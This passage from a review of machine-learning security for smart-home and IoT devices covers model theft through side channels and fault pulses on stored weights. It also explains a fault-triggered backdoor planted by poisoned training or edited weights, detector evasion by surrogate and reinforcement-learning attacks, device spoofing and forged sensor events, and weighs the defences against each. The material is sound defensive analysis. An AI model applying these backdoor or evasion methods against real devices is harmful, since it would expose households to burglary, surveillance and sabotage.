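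*Kraken* (2026) points out that an attacker may not need every weight. It also extends electromagnetic measurements to the far field, beyond the chip's immediate surroundings. Qaiss and colleagues found that extracting an approximate model takes orders of magnitude fewer traces than extracting an exact one, and the approximate copy can still be used to develop adversarial inputs. If the model also answers remote queries, copying it through those queries may take even less effort.

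### Faults in the stored weights

An attacker who can get close to the memory chip can also damage the weights without knowing them. Breier and colleagues stored four image classifiers on a memory chip and fired electromagnetic pulses at it with a low-cost tool. When the weights were stored as 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point numbers, the classifiers lost almost all their accuracy after a single fault injection. With 8-bit integers, VGG-11 still ranked the correct label first for around 70% of images and in its top five for around 90%.

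The pulses caused a broadly similar density of errors in every format, so the difference comes from how much a wrong bit changes the stored value. In a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If every bit of the exponent becomes a one, the stored value may no longer count as a number, and the error then spreads through the calculation. The largest possible error in an 8-bit weight is much smaller. Flipping the top bit of 37 gives −91, so the weight in the earlier example changes from 0.37 to −0.91.

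Quantisation gives much less protection against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip. In an earlier simulated attack that Breier and colleagues summarise, about 13 flips cut the accuracy of networks with 8-bit, 6-bit or 4-bit weights to nearly zero. Choosing those bits requires knowledge of the weights, so this attacker has to copy the model first. The four classifiers in the pulse experiment are also far too big for a microcontroller, and small models have less redundancy to absorb the damage. In a 2025 experiment on hardware for small models, pulses caused accuracy losses of up to 40% in lightweight 8-bit networks and smaller losses in larger ones.

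*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) describes studies of such faults in simulations, on programmable prototype chips and on finished commercial chips. Tests on finished products are more informative about real devices. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2 accelerator in which 21% of pulses succeeded, although the attackers knew nothing about its internals.

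Injecting random faults into a camera's chip is of limited use to a burglar. The owner will soon restart or replace a camera that mislabels everything, and anyone close enough to aim a probe at the chip could simply cut the camera's cable.

### Tampered models and updates

A more useful attack leaves the device working normally until the attacker wants it to fail. Hommes and colleagues built one by combining an altered model with a hardware fault. Their target was an ARM Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller, running 8-bit networks that classified handwritten digits or small colour pictures. The attacker needs access to the model before it reaches the device, and later must get near the device.

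The altered model contains a backdoor that is triggered when one byte in the output of an early layer takes a particular value. Hommes and colleagues planted it in two ways. In the first, they poisoned the training by setting the byte to that value in 10% of the examples and changing the labels of those examples to the target class. In the second, which needs no training data, they edited the trained model's weights so that the byte feeds a strong signal through to the target class. In normal use the byte does not take the trigger value, and the model classifies as accurately as before. A well-timed electromagnetic pulse or a brief disturbance of the supply voltage sets the byte to the trigger value and forces the model to output the target class.

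When a fault produced the intended value, the backdoor worked in 99.2% to 100% of runs on the digits and 95.3% to 100% on the colour pictures. These rates exclude pulses that had no effect or crashed the chip, which Hommes and colleagues count separately. But an attacker can keep trying. If one pulse in five succeeded, ten attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one success.

Most backdoor detectors look for a trigger in the input, but in this attack the scene in front of the camera contains nothing unusual. Hommes and colleagues report that the attack can evade representative detectors. They could adapt existing methods to detect it, but only by making strong assumptions about the fault.

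An attacker could deliver such a model through an update. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* warns that attackers may intercept or alter updates to devices in accessible places, and that small chips struggle to run the cryptography that would protect those updates. One forged update could put the same backdoor into every camera of a product line. Hommes and colleagues assume that the attacker has already tampered with the supply chain, so their results show what an altered model can do once installed but don't measure how easily someone could forge an update.

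*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes a 2021 demonstration, DeepPayload, in which researchers inserted malicious components into compiled models without retraining them and compromised 54 of 116 Android apps.

### Do the defences match the attacks?

The same review counts the papers on each kind of attack and defence, covering work from 2019 to 2025. It gives a total of 71, but its selection table has only 61 technical papers, 17 on attacks and 44 on defences. The difference is probably the ten surveys that it discusses separately. Six of the attack papers concern adversarial inputs, but the review found no papers on defences against them. Four attack papers and 27 defence papers concern model theft and other intellectual property issues. Those 27 are 61% of the defence papers, although the review's abstract gives the share as half and its conclusion as around two thirds.

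These proportions apply better to phones than to sensors, because the review's definition of "on-device" includes smartphones and wearables as well as IoT nodes, and most of the six adversarial papers attack models in Android apps. The review labels only two of the defence papers as TinyML (small models on microcontrollers), and both concern model integrity.

The count of zero also depends partly on the review's method. Its searches for defence papers used "defence" and terms such as "trusted execution", "obfuscation" and "privacy-preserving". A paper about robust classifiers or detecting adversarial inputs could easily contain none of these. The review describes one system, FakeNN, as a defence against both theft and adversarial attacks but lists it under theft. More work has appeared since the cut-off in December 2025, including the AdvScan detector for very small models and *PatchBlock*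 (2026), a lightweight defence against adversarial patches for embedded devices. The emphasis on theft is probably real, but researchers do work on adversarial inputs to small devices.

### What the defences cost

Secure boot and memory locks are among the protections with the least overhead. Secure boot checks a signature on the software before the device runs it, so its main drawback is a delay at start-up. Memory locks are chip settings that stop outsiders from reading or overwriting the chip's storage. Together they block the simplest forms of theft and tampering. However, secure boot will accept a model with a backdoor that entered through the maker's own training data, because the signature only identifies who approved the model.

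A device can also check its model while running. IoTCloak, a 2025 system in the review, uses a microcontroller's built-in watchpoints to detect attempts to write to the memory that holds the model. Cryptographic hardware computes checksums for sensitive data that the watchpoints can't cover. A watchpoint probably would not detect a bit flipped by a pulse, because no instruction writes to the memory in that case.

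*Michscan* (2025) uses power analysis as a defence. It compares a microcontroller's power use with a template recorded earlier, so the user needs neither the model's parameters nor the owner's help. The template has to come from an intact model, because a backdoor already present during recording would be treated as normal. *AttestLLM* (2025), designed for language models on larger devices, checks a few randomly chosen layers at regular intervals. A longer interval saves computing time but leaves tampering undiscovered for longer.

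AttestLLM runs its checks in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that the device's other software cannot read. Memory there is scarce, so SecureQNN, a 2023 system in the review, puts only a model's most sensitive layers in the protected area of a microcontroller, while T-Slices, from the same year, cuts each layer into slices and decrypts them one after another. The review reports "promising results" for many such systems but gives few figures for time or energy, so it is hard to judge how practical they would be on a battery-powered camera. Isolation also doesn't stop adversarial inputs, because the protected model will still misread the sticker.

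The review also cites a 2024 survey of small models on microcontrollers, which judged masking, obfuscation and TLS (the encryption that protects web connections) computationally infeasible on such chips, but adversarial training and secure boot viable. Masking splits each secret value into random parts so that the chip's power use no longer depends on it, which takes more computation per operation. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) is about adding side-channel protection to Edge TPUs, but these are dedicated AI accelerators, so it does not show that a microcontroller could run masking.

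The finding is too broad when applied to TLS. The ESP32, which manufacturers use in smart plugs and bulbs, has hardware support for encryption and can make TLS connections. IoTCloak also relies on cryptographic hardware in a microcontroller. The finding may still hold for chips with a few kilobytes of memory and no such hardware. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* makes the more cautious claim that security modules and trusted execution environments significantly increase cost and power consumption.

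Detectors for adversarial inputs do address the sticker attack. In a simple detector that Xu and Li describe, the model classifies both the input and a smoothed or coarsened copy, and the detector flags the input if the results differ. This takes little extra memory but roughly doubles the computation. Smoothing suits photographs but may erase an important short spike in readings from an industrial sensor.

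Other detectors compare the model's internal values for a new input with those for normal inputs. If each input produces 64 such values at four bytes each, a reference set of 1,000 inputs takes 256 KB, which may be all the memory the chip has. Storing only the averages for ten classes and one shared covariance matrix takes about 19 KB, but this requires stronger assumptions about the data, and the scores can become less accurate as the sensor ages or conditions change.

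An attacker who knows about the detector can look for an input that fools both it and the classifier. Xu and Li therefore accept results as evidence of security only if the attack was adapted to the detector. Detectors can also raise false alarms. A camera that checks one frame a second and wrongly flags 1% of them would raise 864 false alarms a day. Xu and Li suggest responding to weak evidence with a step that uses few resources, such as another reading or a check at the gateway, and keeping resource-intensive responses for cases where several kinds of evidence agree. For the camera, another reading is one more frame, and the burglar's patch would also have to work from the burglar's position in that frame.

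## Attacks on traffic detectors at the gateway

To evade a gateway's detector, an attacker has to change the packets that the detector monitors. These packets may come from the internet or from a device in the house that the attacker already controls. The attacker can't set the detector's inputs directly because software on the gateway computes them from the traffic.

### From packets to an alert

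The gateway first groups packets into flows. A flow is all the packets that travel between the same two addresses and ports under one protocol. A port is a number that identifies which program on the receiving machine a packet is for. When a camera sends a clip to its maker's server, the gateway writes one record of the exchange. The record gives the duration, the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction, and how the connection ended. It may also count flags, which are bits in a packet's header used to open, acknowledge or close a connection.

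One record is not enough to catch a port scan, in which an attacker sends a small probe to one port after another to find out which services a machine offers. A single probe looks much like the failed connection that a laptop makes when the printer is off. North and colleagues therefore gave their detectors measurements that span several flows. Using records from Zeek, an open-source network monitor, they looked back over the last 3, 5, 10, 30 and 60 seconds of traffic from each source. For each window they computed, among other things, the number of flows, the share of connections that failed and the entropy of the ports. The usual formula for entropy is:

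H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of flows that went to a given port, and the sum runs over the ports contacted. A camera that always uses the same port has an entropy of 0 bits, while a scan that touches 1,024 ports once each has an entropy of 10 bits. With the measurements of the flow itself, this makes 154 numbers, which the model uses to assign the flow to a class such as "normal" or "scanning".

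On a small machine, the slowest of the three detectors processes 10.7 flows a second, so it would need about a minute and a half for the 1,000 flows of an ordinary scan.

The response to a suspicious result depends on the gateway. Tolay (2026), in *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge*, proposes treating the model's output as a risk signal and leaving the response to a separate controller. The controller considers the device's role and the local policy, then chooses between an alert, a rate limit, a temporary block, quarantine or a call to the administrator. Every restriction expires and the administrator can undo it, with stricter safeguards for equipment such as heart monitors. The paper presents a design without measurements, but the design addresses a weakness of automatic blocking, which could let an attacker cut off a heart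 monitor by making its traffic look malicious.

A second model at the gateway may identify what type each device is. It uses similar records, including packet sizes and intervals, the services and domain names a device contacts, and its cycles of activity and sleep. The network can then apply rules by type, such as forbidding cameras to send video off the site. (Models that watch household events, such as doors opening, usually run on the smart-home hub.)

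### Changing the numbers and changing the traffic

Many studies use feature-space attacks, in which a researcher takes a flow from a dataset, slightly raises or lowers some of the numbers that describe it, and gives the result directly to the model. In a traffic-space attack, which is much harder, the attacker sends packets and the gateway computes the numbers from them.

The packets must obey the protocol, or the receiver discards them. The features also depend on one another. If 60 packets take two seconds, the rate is 30 packets a second, so a record that lists a rate of 10 describes traffic that nobody could send. The traffic must also still carry out the attack. A password-guessing attack, for example, must still send guesses.

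An invented detector with two features shows what evasion can cost. Let r be the number of packets a second and b the average packet size in bytes, and suppose the detector raises an alarm when z is above 0:

z = 0.05r − 0.01b − 1

An attacker floods a device with 60 packets a second of 60 bytes each, so z = 3 − 0.6 − 1 = 1.4, which triggers the alarm. Slowing to 30 packets a second gives z = 1.5 − 0.6 − 1 = −0.1, which doesn't trigger it, but the attacker then sends only half as many packets in the same time. If the packets were scan probes, the scan would take twice as long.

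The attacker can instead keep sending at the same speed and pad each packet to 201 bytes, which gives z = 3 − 2.01 − 1 = −0.01. Padding raises the attacker's traffic from 3,600 to 12,060 bytes a second, which hardly matters on a broadband line but might on a hijacked sensor with a slow radio link. Some packets also have a fixed format with no room for padding.

In a feature-space attack, a researcher could set the rate to 30 without changing the packet count or duration. The model would classify the flow as benign, but an attacker could reproduce this result only by sending packets more slowly.

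### One gradient step and a stand-in for the model

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the single-step attack mentioned earlier, has this formula:

x′ = x + e · sign(∇L)

∇L is the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each feature. The method keeps only the sign of each slope and moves every feature by the same amount e. In the invented detector, the correct answer for the flood is "attack", so the loss rises as z falls. The step lowers r and raises b, which makes z = 1.4 − 0.06e. With e = 24, the attacker sends 36 packets a second, each 84 bytes long, and z is −0.04. The flood keeps 60% of its packet rate, compared with 50% when the attacker only slows it down.

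Changing packets per second and bytes by the same 24 units makes little sense, so real detectors usually rescale their features to a common range first. A bigger problem is that FGSM changes every feature. On a real flow record, it would also change the number of bytes the victim sends back, which the attacker doesn't choose, and turn the code for a protocol into a fraction. Researchers can restrict the changes to features that an attacker controls, but plain FGSM doesn't. *Roadmap of Adversarial Machine Learning in Internet of Things-Enabled Security Systems* (Harbi, Medani and colleagues, 2024) reviews 16 papers from 2020 to 2024, and FGSM is nevertheless the most common attack in them.

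FGSM also needs the model's gradient. An outsider doesn't have it, and a decision tree has no useful gradient because its output stays constant as a feature changes, then jumps. Attackers avoid both problems by crafting adversarial inputs on a substitute model, or surrogate, and using them against the target. Harbi and colleagues describe a study in which Qiu and others used this method against Kitsune, a system that detects anomalies in IoT traffic. The attacker knew how Kitsune works in general but not its parameters. Qiu and colleagues copied the model using limited training data, identified the features that most influenced its output and applied FGSM.

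### A surrogate attack that respects the traffic's limits

*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, from March 2026, describes a surrogate attack that takes account of what an outsider can change. Of its 13 features, the attacker directly controls flow duration, packets sent and bytes sent. Total packets, total bytes and three packet rates follow from these. The paper treats the other five features as fixed, namely the packets and bytes returned, the protocol and the two port numbers. This is a little stricter than necessary, because a sender can usually choose its own port number.

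The method needs no gradient. It calculates the average of each feature over normal traffic and moves the malicious flow towards that average. In the form used in the paper's pseudocode, each try computes:

x′ = x + c · t · (m − x)

Here x is the feature's original value, m is its average in normal flows, t is the step number, from 1 to 10, and c is a small constant. If c were 0.1 and normal flows averaged 12 seconds, a 2-second malicious flow would last 3 seconds at the first step and 4 at the second. At each step the method tries changing one feature alone, then pairs, then all three. It pulls any impossible value back into the permitted range and checks whether the surrogate now labels the flow normal. A large share of the flows succeeded at the first step.

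The test used two public datasets, ToN-IoT and BoT-IoT. The defender's detectors were trained on one half of each dataset and the attacker's surrogates on the other. Both sides used four types of model: k-nearest neighbours (which compares a flow with the most similar known ones), a decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost (which adds up the outputs of many small trees). The attacker never queried the defender's detectors, so the setting was stricter than the paper's definition of black-box requires, since that definition allows queries.

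All the detectors scored above 90% on unaltered traffic. After the attack, XGBoost's detection rate for distributed floods (attacks from many machines at once) fell from 100% to 14% on BoT-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. Every detector's rate for backdoor traffic (remote access to a hijacked machine, not a poisoned model) fell from over 90% to under 10%. Averaged over the surrogates, the overall detection rate was 49% for k-nearest neighbours, 52% for the decision tree, 53% for the random forest and 64% for XGBoost.

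The changes were small. On ToN-IoT, the average change in duration ranged from 0.10 to 1.05 seconds across attacks, and computing an altered flow took less than two seconds on average. An attacker could probably tolerate a delay of that size in most attacks. However, the study altered records in a dataset and reports no test with live traffic, so it is unclear whether the slowed or padded attacks would still harm their targets. Both halves of the dataset also come from the same laboratory network, so a real attacker who tries to imitate someone else's home network from public information would probably end up with a worse surrogate.

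### A port scanner that learns from the verdict

In their October 2026 experiment, North and colleagues used live packets to test three detectors. One was XGBoost, and the others were neural networks: a one-dimensional convolutional network (1D-CNN), which looks for patterns among neighbouring inputs, and a simpler multilayer perceptron (MLP). All three were trained on ToN-IoT and ran on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, where they acted as gateway detectors for probes sent to the Pi itself.

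The attacker was a reinforcement-learning program, which improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. Before each probe it chose a delay between 0.1 and 5 seconds, one of five flag settings and one of five payload sizes, which gave it 1,250 combinations. It then learned how the detector had classified the probe:

- normal: reward of 1 − d/5, where d is the delay in seconds
- scanning: reward of −1
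- any other class: reward of 0

The d/5 term reduces the reward to zero for a probe that waits the full five seconds, even if it passes. Without this term, the program might have learned only to wait. A deep Q-network (DQN), a type of neural network, estimated the long-term reward of each combination. In each training run, the program sent 10,000 probes in 500 episodes of 20, while the detector stayed the same.

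North and colleagues repeated the training with three levels of access to the detector's features. In the black-box setting, the program received no features and learned only from the reward. In the grey-box setting it received the 20 most important features, and in the white-box setting all 154. None of the settings included the model's parameters. For each detector, the table shows the share of ordinary scan probes it caught and the share of the program's probes it passed as normal (the evasion rate). The evasion rates cover the last 50 episodes and are averages over three runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

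| Detector | Ordinary scan caught | Evasion, no features | Evasion, 20 features | Evasion, all 154 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 99.8% | 92.9 ± 2.8% | 61.9 ± 19.0% | 76.9 ± 2.3% |
| 1D-CNN | 98.0% | 84.3 ± 12.3% | 84.9 ± 3.9% | 98.1 ± 0.4% |
| MLP | 91.1% | 97.6 ± 1.8% | 96.3 ± 0.5% | 98.3 ± 1.8% |

Giving the attacker more information helped it against the 1D-CNN, made almost no difference against the MLP and hurt it against XGBoost. The 61.9% figure is uncertain because its three runs ranged from 37.8% to 84.2%. North and colleagues suspected that the DQN's known tendency to overestimate rewards might be the cause, so they repeated the best run with a version that corrects for this. Evasion fell from 84.2% to 46.2%, which makes overestimation an unlikely main cause. One possible explanation is that the program's own probes keep changing the sliding-window features it observes.

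The three results without features are not fully independent. In two of the three runs, the program sent exactly the same sequence of probes to all three detectors, because the runs started from the same random numbers and the different rewards never changed its choices. A much simpler learner, which keeps the average reward of each combination, sent different sequences to the three detectors. It reached evasion rates of 97.4% against XGBoost, 99.8% against the 1D-CNN and 98.1% against the MLP, but in only one run each. An attacker who can see the verdicts therefore seems to need neither the features nor a neural network.

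It is harder to tell how much of the success came from learning. The ordinary scan was a standard scan of 1,000 ports, and North and colleagues report no slow scan by a program that doesn't learn. Against the MLP, the first probe passed in about 96% to 98% of episodes. About a fifth of the program's choices over a whole run were random, so most of its random first probes must have passed too. The MLP may simply have failed to recognise probes that did not arrive in the usual rapid burst.

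A probe can pass the detector and still reveal nothing about the target. A normal scan sends a SYN packet, which asks to open a connection. An open port accepts with a SYN-ACK packet, and a closed one refuses with a reset. Of 19,436 SYN probes in the logs, 42 reached open ports and received a SYN-ACK. The program could also send an unsolicited SYN-ACK. All 5,940 of those probes got a reset, whatever the port's state, so they did not appear to reveal open ports. These counts come from the transfer tests and the repeat runs, and they rely on the experiment's own record of each port's state, which was wrong in one case that the team checked.

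In the first of the three runs, 72% of the probes against the 1D-CNN with full features were SYN-ACKs. Much of the near-perfect evasion in the table therefore came from probes that could not reveal which services the house runs. Against XGBoost, the program also moved from SYN to SYN-ACK when it had more features, but there it evaded detection less often and its probes were less useful. The reward depended only on evasion, not on finding open ports.

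North and colleagues also tested whether the learned behaviour transfers. They froze five trained programs and ran each for 25 episodes against a detector it had not trained on.

| Trained against | Features | Tested against | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | None | 1D-CNN | 99.8% |
| XGBoost | 20 | 1D-CNN | 99.8% |
| XGBoost | All 154 | 1D-CNN | 96.8% |
| 1D-CNN | All 154 | XGBoost | 65.0% |
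| MLP | 20 | XGBoost | 0.4% |

Transfer rates ranged from 0.4% to 99.8%, so quoting any single rate is risky. The spread also bears on whether one detector can back up another. In the tests with 20 features, the program received the new detector's top 20, which were mostly different from those it had trained on. The top-20 lists for XGBoost and the 1D-CNN share only six features.

For a gateway, the most important assumption is that the attacker learns the detector's verdict. A gateway that blocks suspicious traffic reveals this verdict because the sender stops getting replies. A temporary block like the one Tolay proposes would therefore give the attacker a noisy version of the reward. The gateway could obscure this signal by delaying the block or applying it to a whole device, but a delay lets the attack run longer.

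### Posing as another device

The same techniques work on models that identify device types. *IoTGAN* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents an early example, in which an attacker who controls a device tries to have it identified as another type. The attack first trains a surrogate of the identification model. A second neural network then learns to alter the device's traffic features until the surrogate misidentifies the device. It leaves unchanged the features the device needs to work and adds random noise to each of the others, up to 10% of the feature's value.

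Hou and colleagues tested this attack on traffic from 28 devices. It cut the accuracy of five types of identification model from about 92% to 99% to less than 0.3%. Making a device pass for a chosen type was harder. For most pairs of types, such as a camera posing as a hub or a hub posing as a healthcare device, the attack succeeded 85% to 94% of the time, but swaps between cameras and switches succeeded only 68% to 77% of the time. A camera has to send video, which is more traffic than a light switch has reason to produce.

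The near-zero identification rates depend on assumptions that favor the attacker. The attacker can see the network administrator's identification results, which in most homes never leave the gateway, and the surrogate models were trained on the same dataset as the models they imitated. An attacker who had to guess how the gateway classifies a rogue camera would probably be less successful at disguising it.

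As a defence, Hou and colleagues identified devices by their radio signals instead of their traffic. Small manufacturing flaws alter each transmitter's signal, and the path to the receiver alters it further. This method identified devices correctly about 98% of the time without IoTGAN and about 95% with it. But IoTGAN manipulates traffic features, so this result is little evidence that the defence would work against an attacker who manipulates the radio signal, as in the 2021 study mentioned earlier. The defence also needs a receiver that measures the signal's phase and angle of arrival, and it can't help with traffic from the internet.

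### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds altered examples to the training data with their correct labels. In its usual form, it replaces the ordinary training goal with this one:

choose θ to minimise the total, over all training examples, of the largest L(f(x + d; θ), y) with ‖d‖ ≤ e

In adversarial training, the defender has to generate an attack on every training example before the model learns from it. With ten gradient steps per example, training takes roughly ten times as long. The finished model is no bigger or slower than one trained without attacks, which suits a gateway that downloads its detector from elsewhere.

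Training a detector on altered attack traffic often causes it to make more mistakes on ordinary traffic. In the invented example, the defender would add the padded flood, with 60 packets a second of 201 bytes, to the training data and label it "attack". If a camera's normal video stream has the same rate and packet size, the detector can't flag one without flagging the other. Training on altered flows that no attacker could send wastes effort and may add false alarms without improving security.

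Published results differ on whether adversarial training reduces accuracy on normal traffic. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* warns that it often does, and that it takes a lot of computing. *RobEns* (Alkadi, Al-Ahmadi and Ben Ismail, 2024) combines adversarial training with feature squeezing, which makes inputs coarser so that small changes disappear, and reports that accuracy on unaltered traffic held up. The study tested six detectors, two of them ensembles that combine several models, against four standard attacks on three datasets. The highest accuracy under black-box attack was 100%. A detector that does very well on attacks resembling its training examples can still fail on a different one.

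### Ensembles

An ensemble forces an attacker to fool several models at once. The defence in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* is an ensemble that filters traffic before it reaches the main detector. It has 13 small detectors, one for each flow feature, trained to tell altered flows from unaltered ones. The filter weights each detector by its reliability on separate data and combines their results using either Bayesian fusion or Dempster–Shafer combination. The table gives the average detection rates for altered attacks.

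| Main detector | No filter | Bayesian | Dempster–Shafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 49% | 68% | 68% |
| Random forest | 53% | 67% | 70% |
| Decision tree | 52% | 60% | 63% |
| XGBoost | 64% | 70% | 74% |

With the better rule, the filter raises detection rates by 10 to 19 percentage points, but it still misses at least a quarter of the altered attacks. In one combination, the decision tree with the Bayesian rule, the filter lowered the detection rate from 50% to 39%. The reported detection rates don't show how many ordinary flows the filter would stop. Processing takes about 2.3 times as long as with a single model, which could be a problem for a gateway that handles only ten or twenty flows a second.

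The filter was trained on examples of the same attack it then faced, and the attacker did not try to evade it. Each small detector examines one feature, so none can detect an unlikely pairing of two features. An attacker who knew this could keep every feature within its normal range and mainly change how the features combine.

### Choosing a defence for each flow

In *DYNAMITE*, Chen, Gungor and colleagues (2025) observed that no single defence works best against every attack. They trained nine defences, recorded which one did best on each altered flow, and trained an XGBoost model to choose a defence for each new flow. They used one attack strength for training and others for testing. *SAGE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to ten defences, nine attacks and four datasets. It also selects the most informative flows for training the selector, in some cases only 1% of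 them.

The average improvements over the best single defence given in the abstracts of DYNAMITE (65.8%) and SAGE (201%) are far larger than the typical ones. Both are gains in macro F1, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are right and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. They were measured on WUSTL-IIoT, a dataset of industrial traffic, by averaging the relative gains over the attacks. One attack, DeepFool, dominates the averages because the best single defence scored almost nothing against it. In its tests, SAGE raised the score against DeepFool from 2.13 to 40.47, a gain of 1,800%.

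The average scores themselves changed much less:

| System and dataset | No defence | Best single defence | Selected defence | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DYNAMITE, UNSW-NB15 | 38.10 | 69.59 | 77.49 | 79.20 |
| DYNAMITE, WUSTL-IIoT | 32.28 | 58.52 | 66.73 | 75.23 |
| SAGE, UNSW-NB15 | 35.79 | 76.23 | 85.03 | 93.40 |
| SAGE, WUSTL-IIoT | 30.19 | 59.49 | 61.43 | 83.33 |
| SAGE, X-IIoTID | 18.01 | 80.25 | 84.85 | 95.85 |
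| SAGE, Edge-IIoTset | 70.56 | 79.65 | 82.61 | 86.45 |

On WUSTL-IIoT, the source of SAGE's headline figure, the selector gained about two points on average but did worse than the best single defence on five of the nine attacks. Most of the benefit comes from having any reasonable defence. These scores are also indirect, because they average the overall F1 scores of the chosen defences instead of scoring the final answer for each flow.

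On unaltered traffic, SAGE scored between 94.79 and 98.84, higher than the unprotected detector on three datasets and 0.23 points lower on X-IIoTID. Selecting a defence took about a millisecond or less per flow, compared with 23 to 27 milliseconds for trying them all. But Chen and colleagues measured these times on a server with 16 processor cores and a data-centre graphics card. A gateway would be slower and would also need room for ten defended models plus the selector.

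SAGE performs poorly against some attacks that its selector was not trained on. Leaving DeepFool out of the training lowered the score against it on WUSTL-IIoT from 36.24 to 0.99. Leaving out CaFA, an attack that keeps altered records consistent with known rules in the data, lowered the score against CaFA on Edge-IIoTset from 70.51 to 31.13. The average over all attacks fell by only a few points, but SAGE would still be weak against an attacker who used the omitted attack.

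### Attackers who adapt

The tests of DYNAMITE and SAGE used fixed sets of altered records, and none targeted the selector. An attacker who knew about the selector could look for flows that it sends to the weakest defence. In North and colleagues' experiment, the attacker adapted after each probe, but the detectors had no defence. None of these studies tests the case a defender most needs to know about, in which an attacker adjusts to the defence of a gateway detector.

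North and colleagues suggest varying the detector's threshold at random and retraining it regularly, but they tested neither. If the invented detector's threshold were drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5 instead of staying at 0, the padded flood at z = −0.01 would set off the alarm about half the time. An attacker who relies on slowing down would have to send no more than 22 packets a second, instead of 30, to be safe. The random threshold would also cause false alarms on ordinary flows that score between −0.5 and 0. Retraining could make a learned scan out of date, but it also gives the attacker a chance to poison the new training data.

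## Attacks on smart-home hubs and assistants

A traffic detector at the gateway may record that a door lock sent a short encrypted message at 18:04. The smart-home hub can read the message, "front door unlocked", because the lock addressed it to the hub. The hub may also record who is in which room, the commands people give and the rules that connect devices. Its models use this information, so an attacker tries to mislead them by forging events instead of reshaping packets.

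### Forged events

Many hubs follow automation rules, in which an event at one device triggers an action at another. *IoTWarden* (Alam, Jahan and Wang, 2024) describes a home where a fire alarm makes the hub unlock the front door. An attacker who sends the hub a false fire alarm can open the door without attacking the lock. The attacker in the paper uses ghost devices, programs that use stolen IDs and credentials to imitate real devices.

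*Evasion Attacks and Defenses on Smart Home Physical Event Verification* (Ozmen, Song and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of forgery. Spoofing reports an event that did not happen, so the hub lists a lamp as on when it is off. Masking suppresses the report of a real event, so the hub lists a sounding alarm as silent.

Both are attacks on machine learning only if the hub uses a model to judge whether an event is genuine, rather than simply following its rules. Some models compare the event with the household's habits, and others compare it with readings from nearby sensors.

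### Learning a household's routine

An event-sequence detector learns how likely each event is after the ones before it. Surprisal, a common measure of how unusual an event is, equals −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives the event. For example, a hub might open the garage when a car arrives. If the detector gives "car arrived" a probability of 0.005 in mid-afternoon, the event has a surprisal of 7.6 bits. With an alarm threshold of 4 bits, a forged arrival at that time sets off the alarm.

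An attacker who knows the routine can forge another event before "car arrived". If "driveway gate opened" has a probability of 0.10, and "car arrived" has a probability of 0.60 once the gate has opened, the two events score 3.3 and 0.7 bits. Neither score reaches the threshold, so the garage opens. A detector that adds the scores of several events would make this harder, but it must also allow for days when the residents do something unusual.

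Attackers can learn the routine the same way the detector does. Alam and colleagues trained a neural network on the order of events in 24 hours of smart-home data. After the ninth round of training, its accuracy on held-out data was usually above 99%. They used the network to work out which sequences an attacker would choose. Their defence is a reinforcement-learning program that learns to block more triggers as the attacker completes more of the chain. They tested it in simulation and assumed the attacker could not compromise the hub or the sensors that check events.

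### False occupancy readings

*SHATTER* (Haque, Ngouen and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker with much more access. The target is a heating and cooling system that sends air to each room according to who is there and what they are doing. The attacker wants to raise the energy bill, knows the control program and the detector in full, and can read and change the sensor data, for example from a compromised router. The data cover occupancy, temperature, carbon dioxide and appliance status. The attacker cannot access the controller, fans or vents.

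The detector records when each person enters a room and how long they stay. It groups past visits into clusters and draws a boundary around each one. If a resident often showers for 20 to 30 minutes at 2 pm, a 25-minute visit to the bathroom at that hour falls inside a cluster. A visit outside every cluster sets off an alarm.

The attacker gains most by faking occupancy in the kitchen, because heating and cooling for an active person there costs about 20 times as much as in the bedroom. But the attacker can't report someone in the kitchen all day, since the detector accepts only lengths of stay that it has learned for that hour. Each resident must also be in exactly one place at any time, and the false temperature and carbon dioxide readings must match the false occupancy. With four rooms and 1,440 minutes in a day, one person has 4¹⁴⁴⁰ possible schedules. SHATTER therefore plans ten minutes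 at a time, which reduces the number to about a million for each ten-minute window.

Haque and colleagues tested the attack on a month of records from two homes with two residents each. The table shows the monthly energy cost under attack when the attacker has all the detector's training data. The row for fixed rules comes from an older attack on a system without a learned detector.

| Detector | House A | House B |
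|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | $776 | $519 |
| K-means clusters | $745 | $455 |
| DBSCAN clusters | $550 | $300 |

The normal cost in House A was $245, so the bill more than doubled even with the better detector. K-means puts every past visit into a cluster, even odd ones, which widens the boundaries. DBSCAN discards isolated visits, so it leaves less room for false ones. Yet when Haque and colleagues tested both detectors on the older attack, K-means did better for three of the four residents. A defender who relied on that test would have chosen the detector that lets through more expensive attacks.

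The attacker can also switch on appliances with voice commands that people can't hear, but only in empty rooms, where nobody would notice. This added about $125 a month to costs in House A and $60 in House B. When the attacker could falsify readings in only two of the four rooms, the extra cost fell to $34 and $5. When the attacker could falsify all the readings but switch on only three of the 13 appliances, the extra cost was still $93 and $51, so protecting the sensors helps more than protecting the appliances.

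Haque and colleagues also built a model home at 1/24 scale, with light bulbs in place of people and appliances. They altered messages on its network so that both residents seemed to be cooking while one was showering and the other was napping. Energy use rose by 78% in a test based on one hour of data. The effect was this large partly because the detector, DBSCAN, was weak. It had at most a month of training data and classified only 67% to 83% of normal visits and older attacks correctly.

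### Checking an event against other sensors

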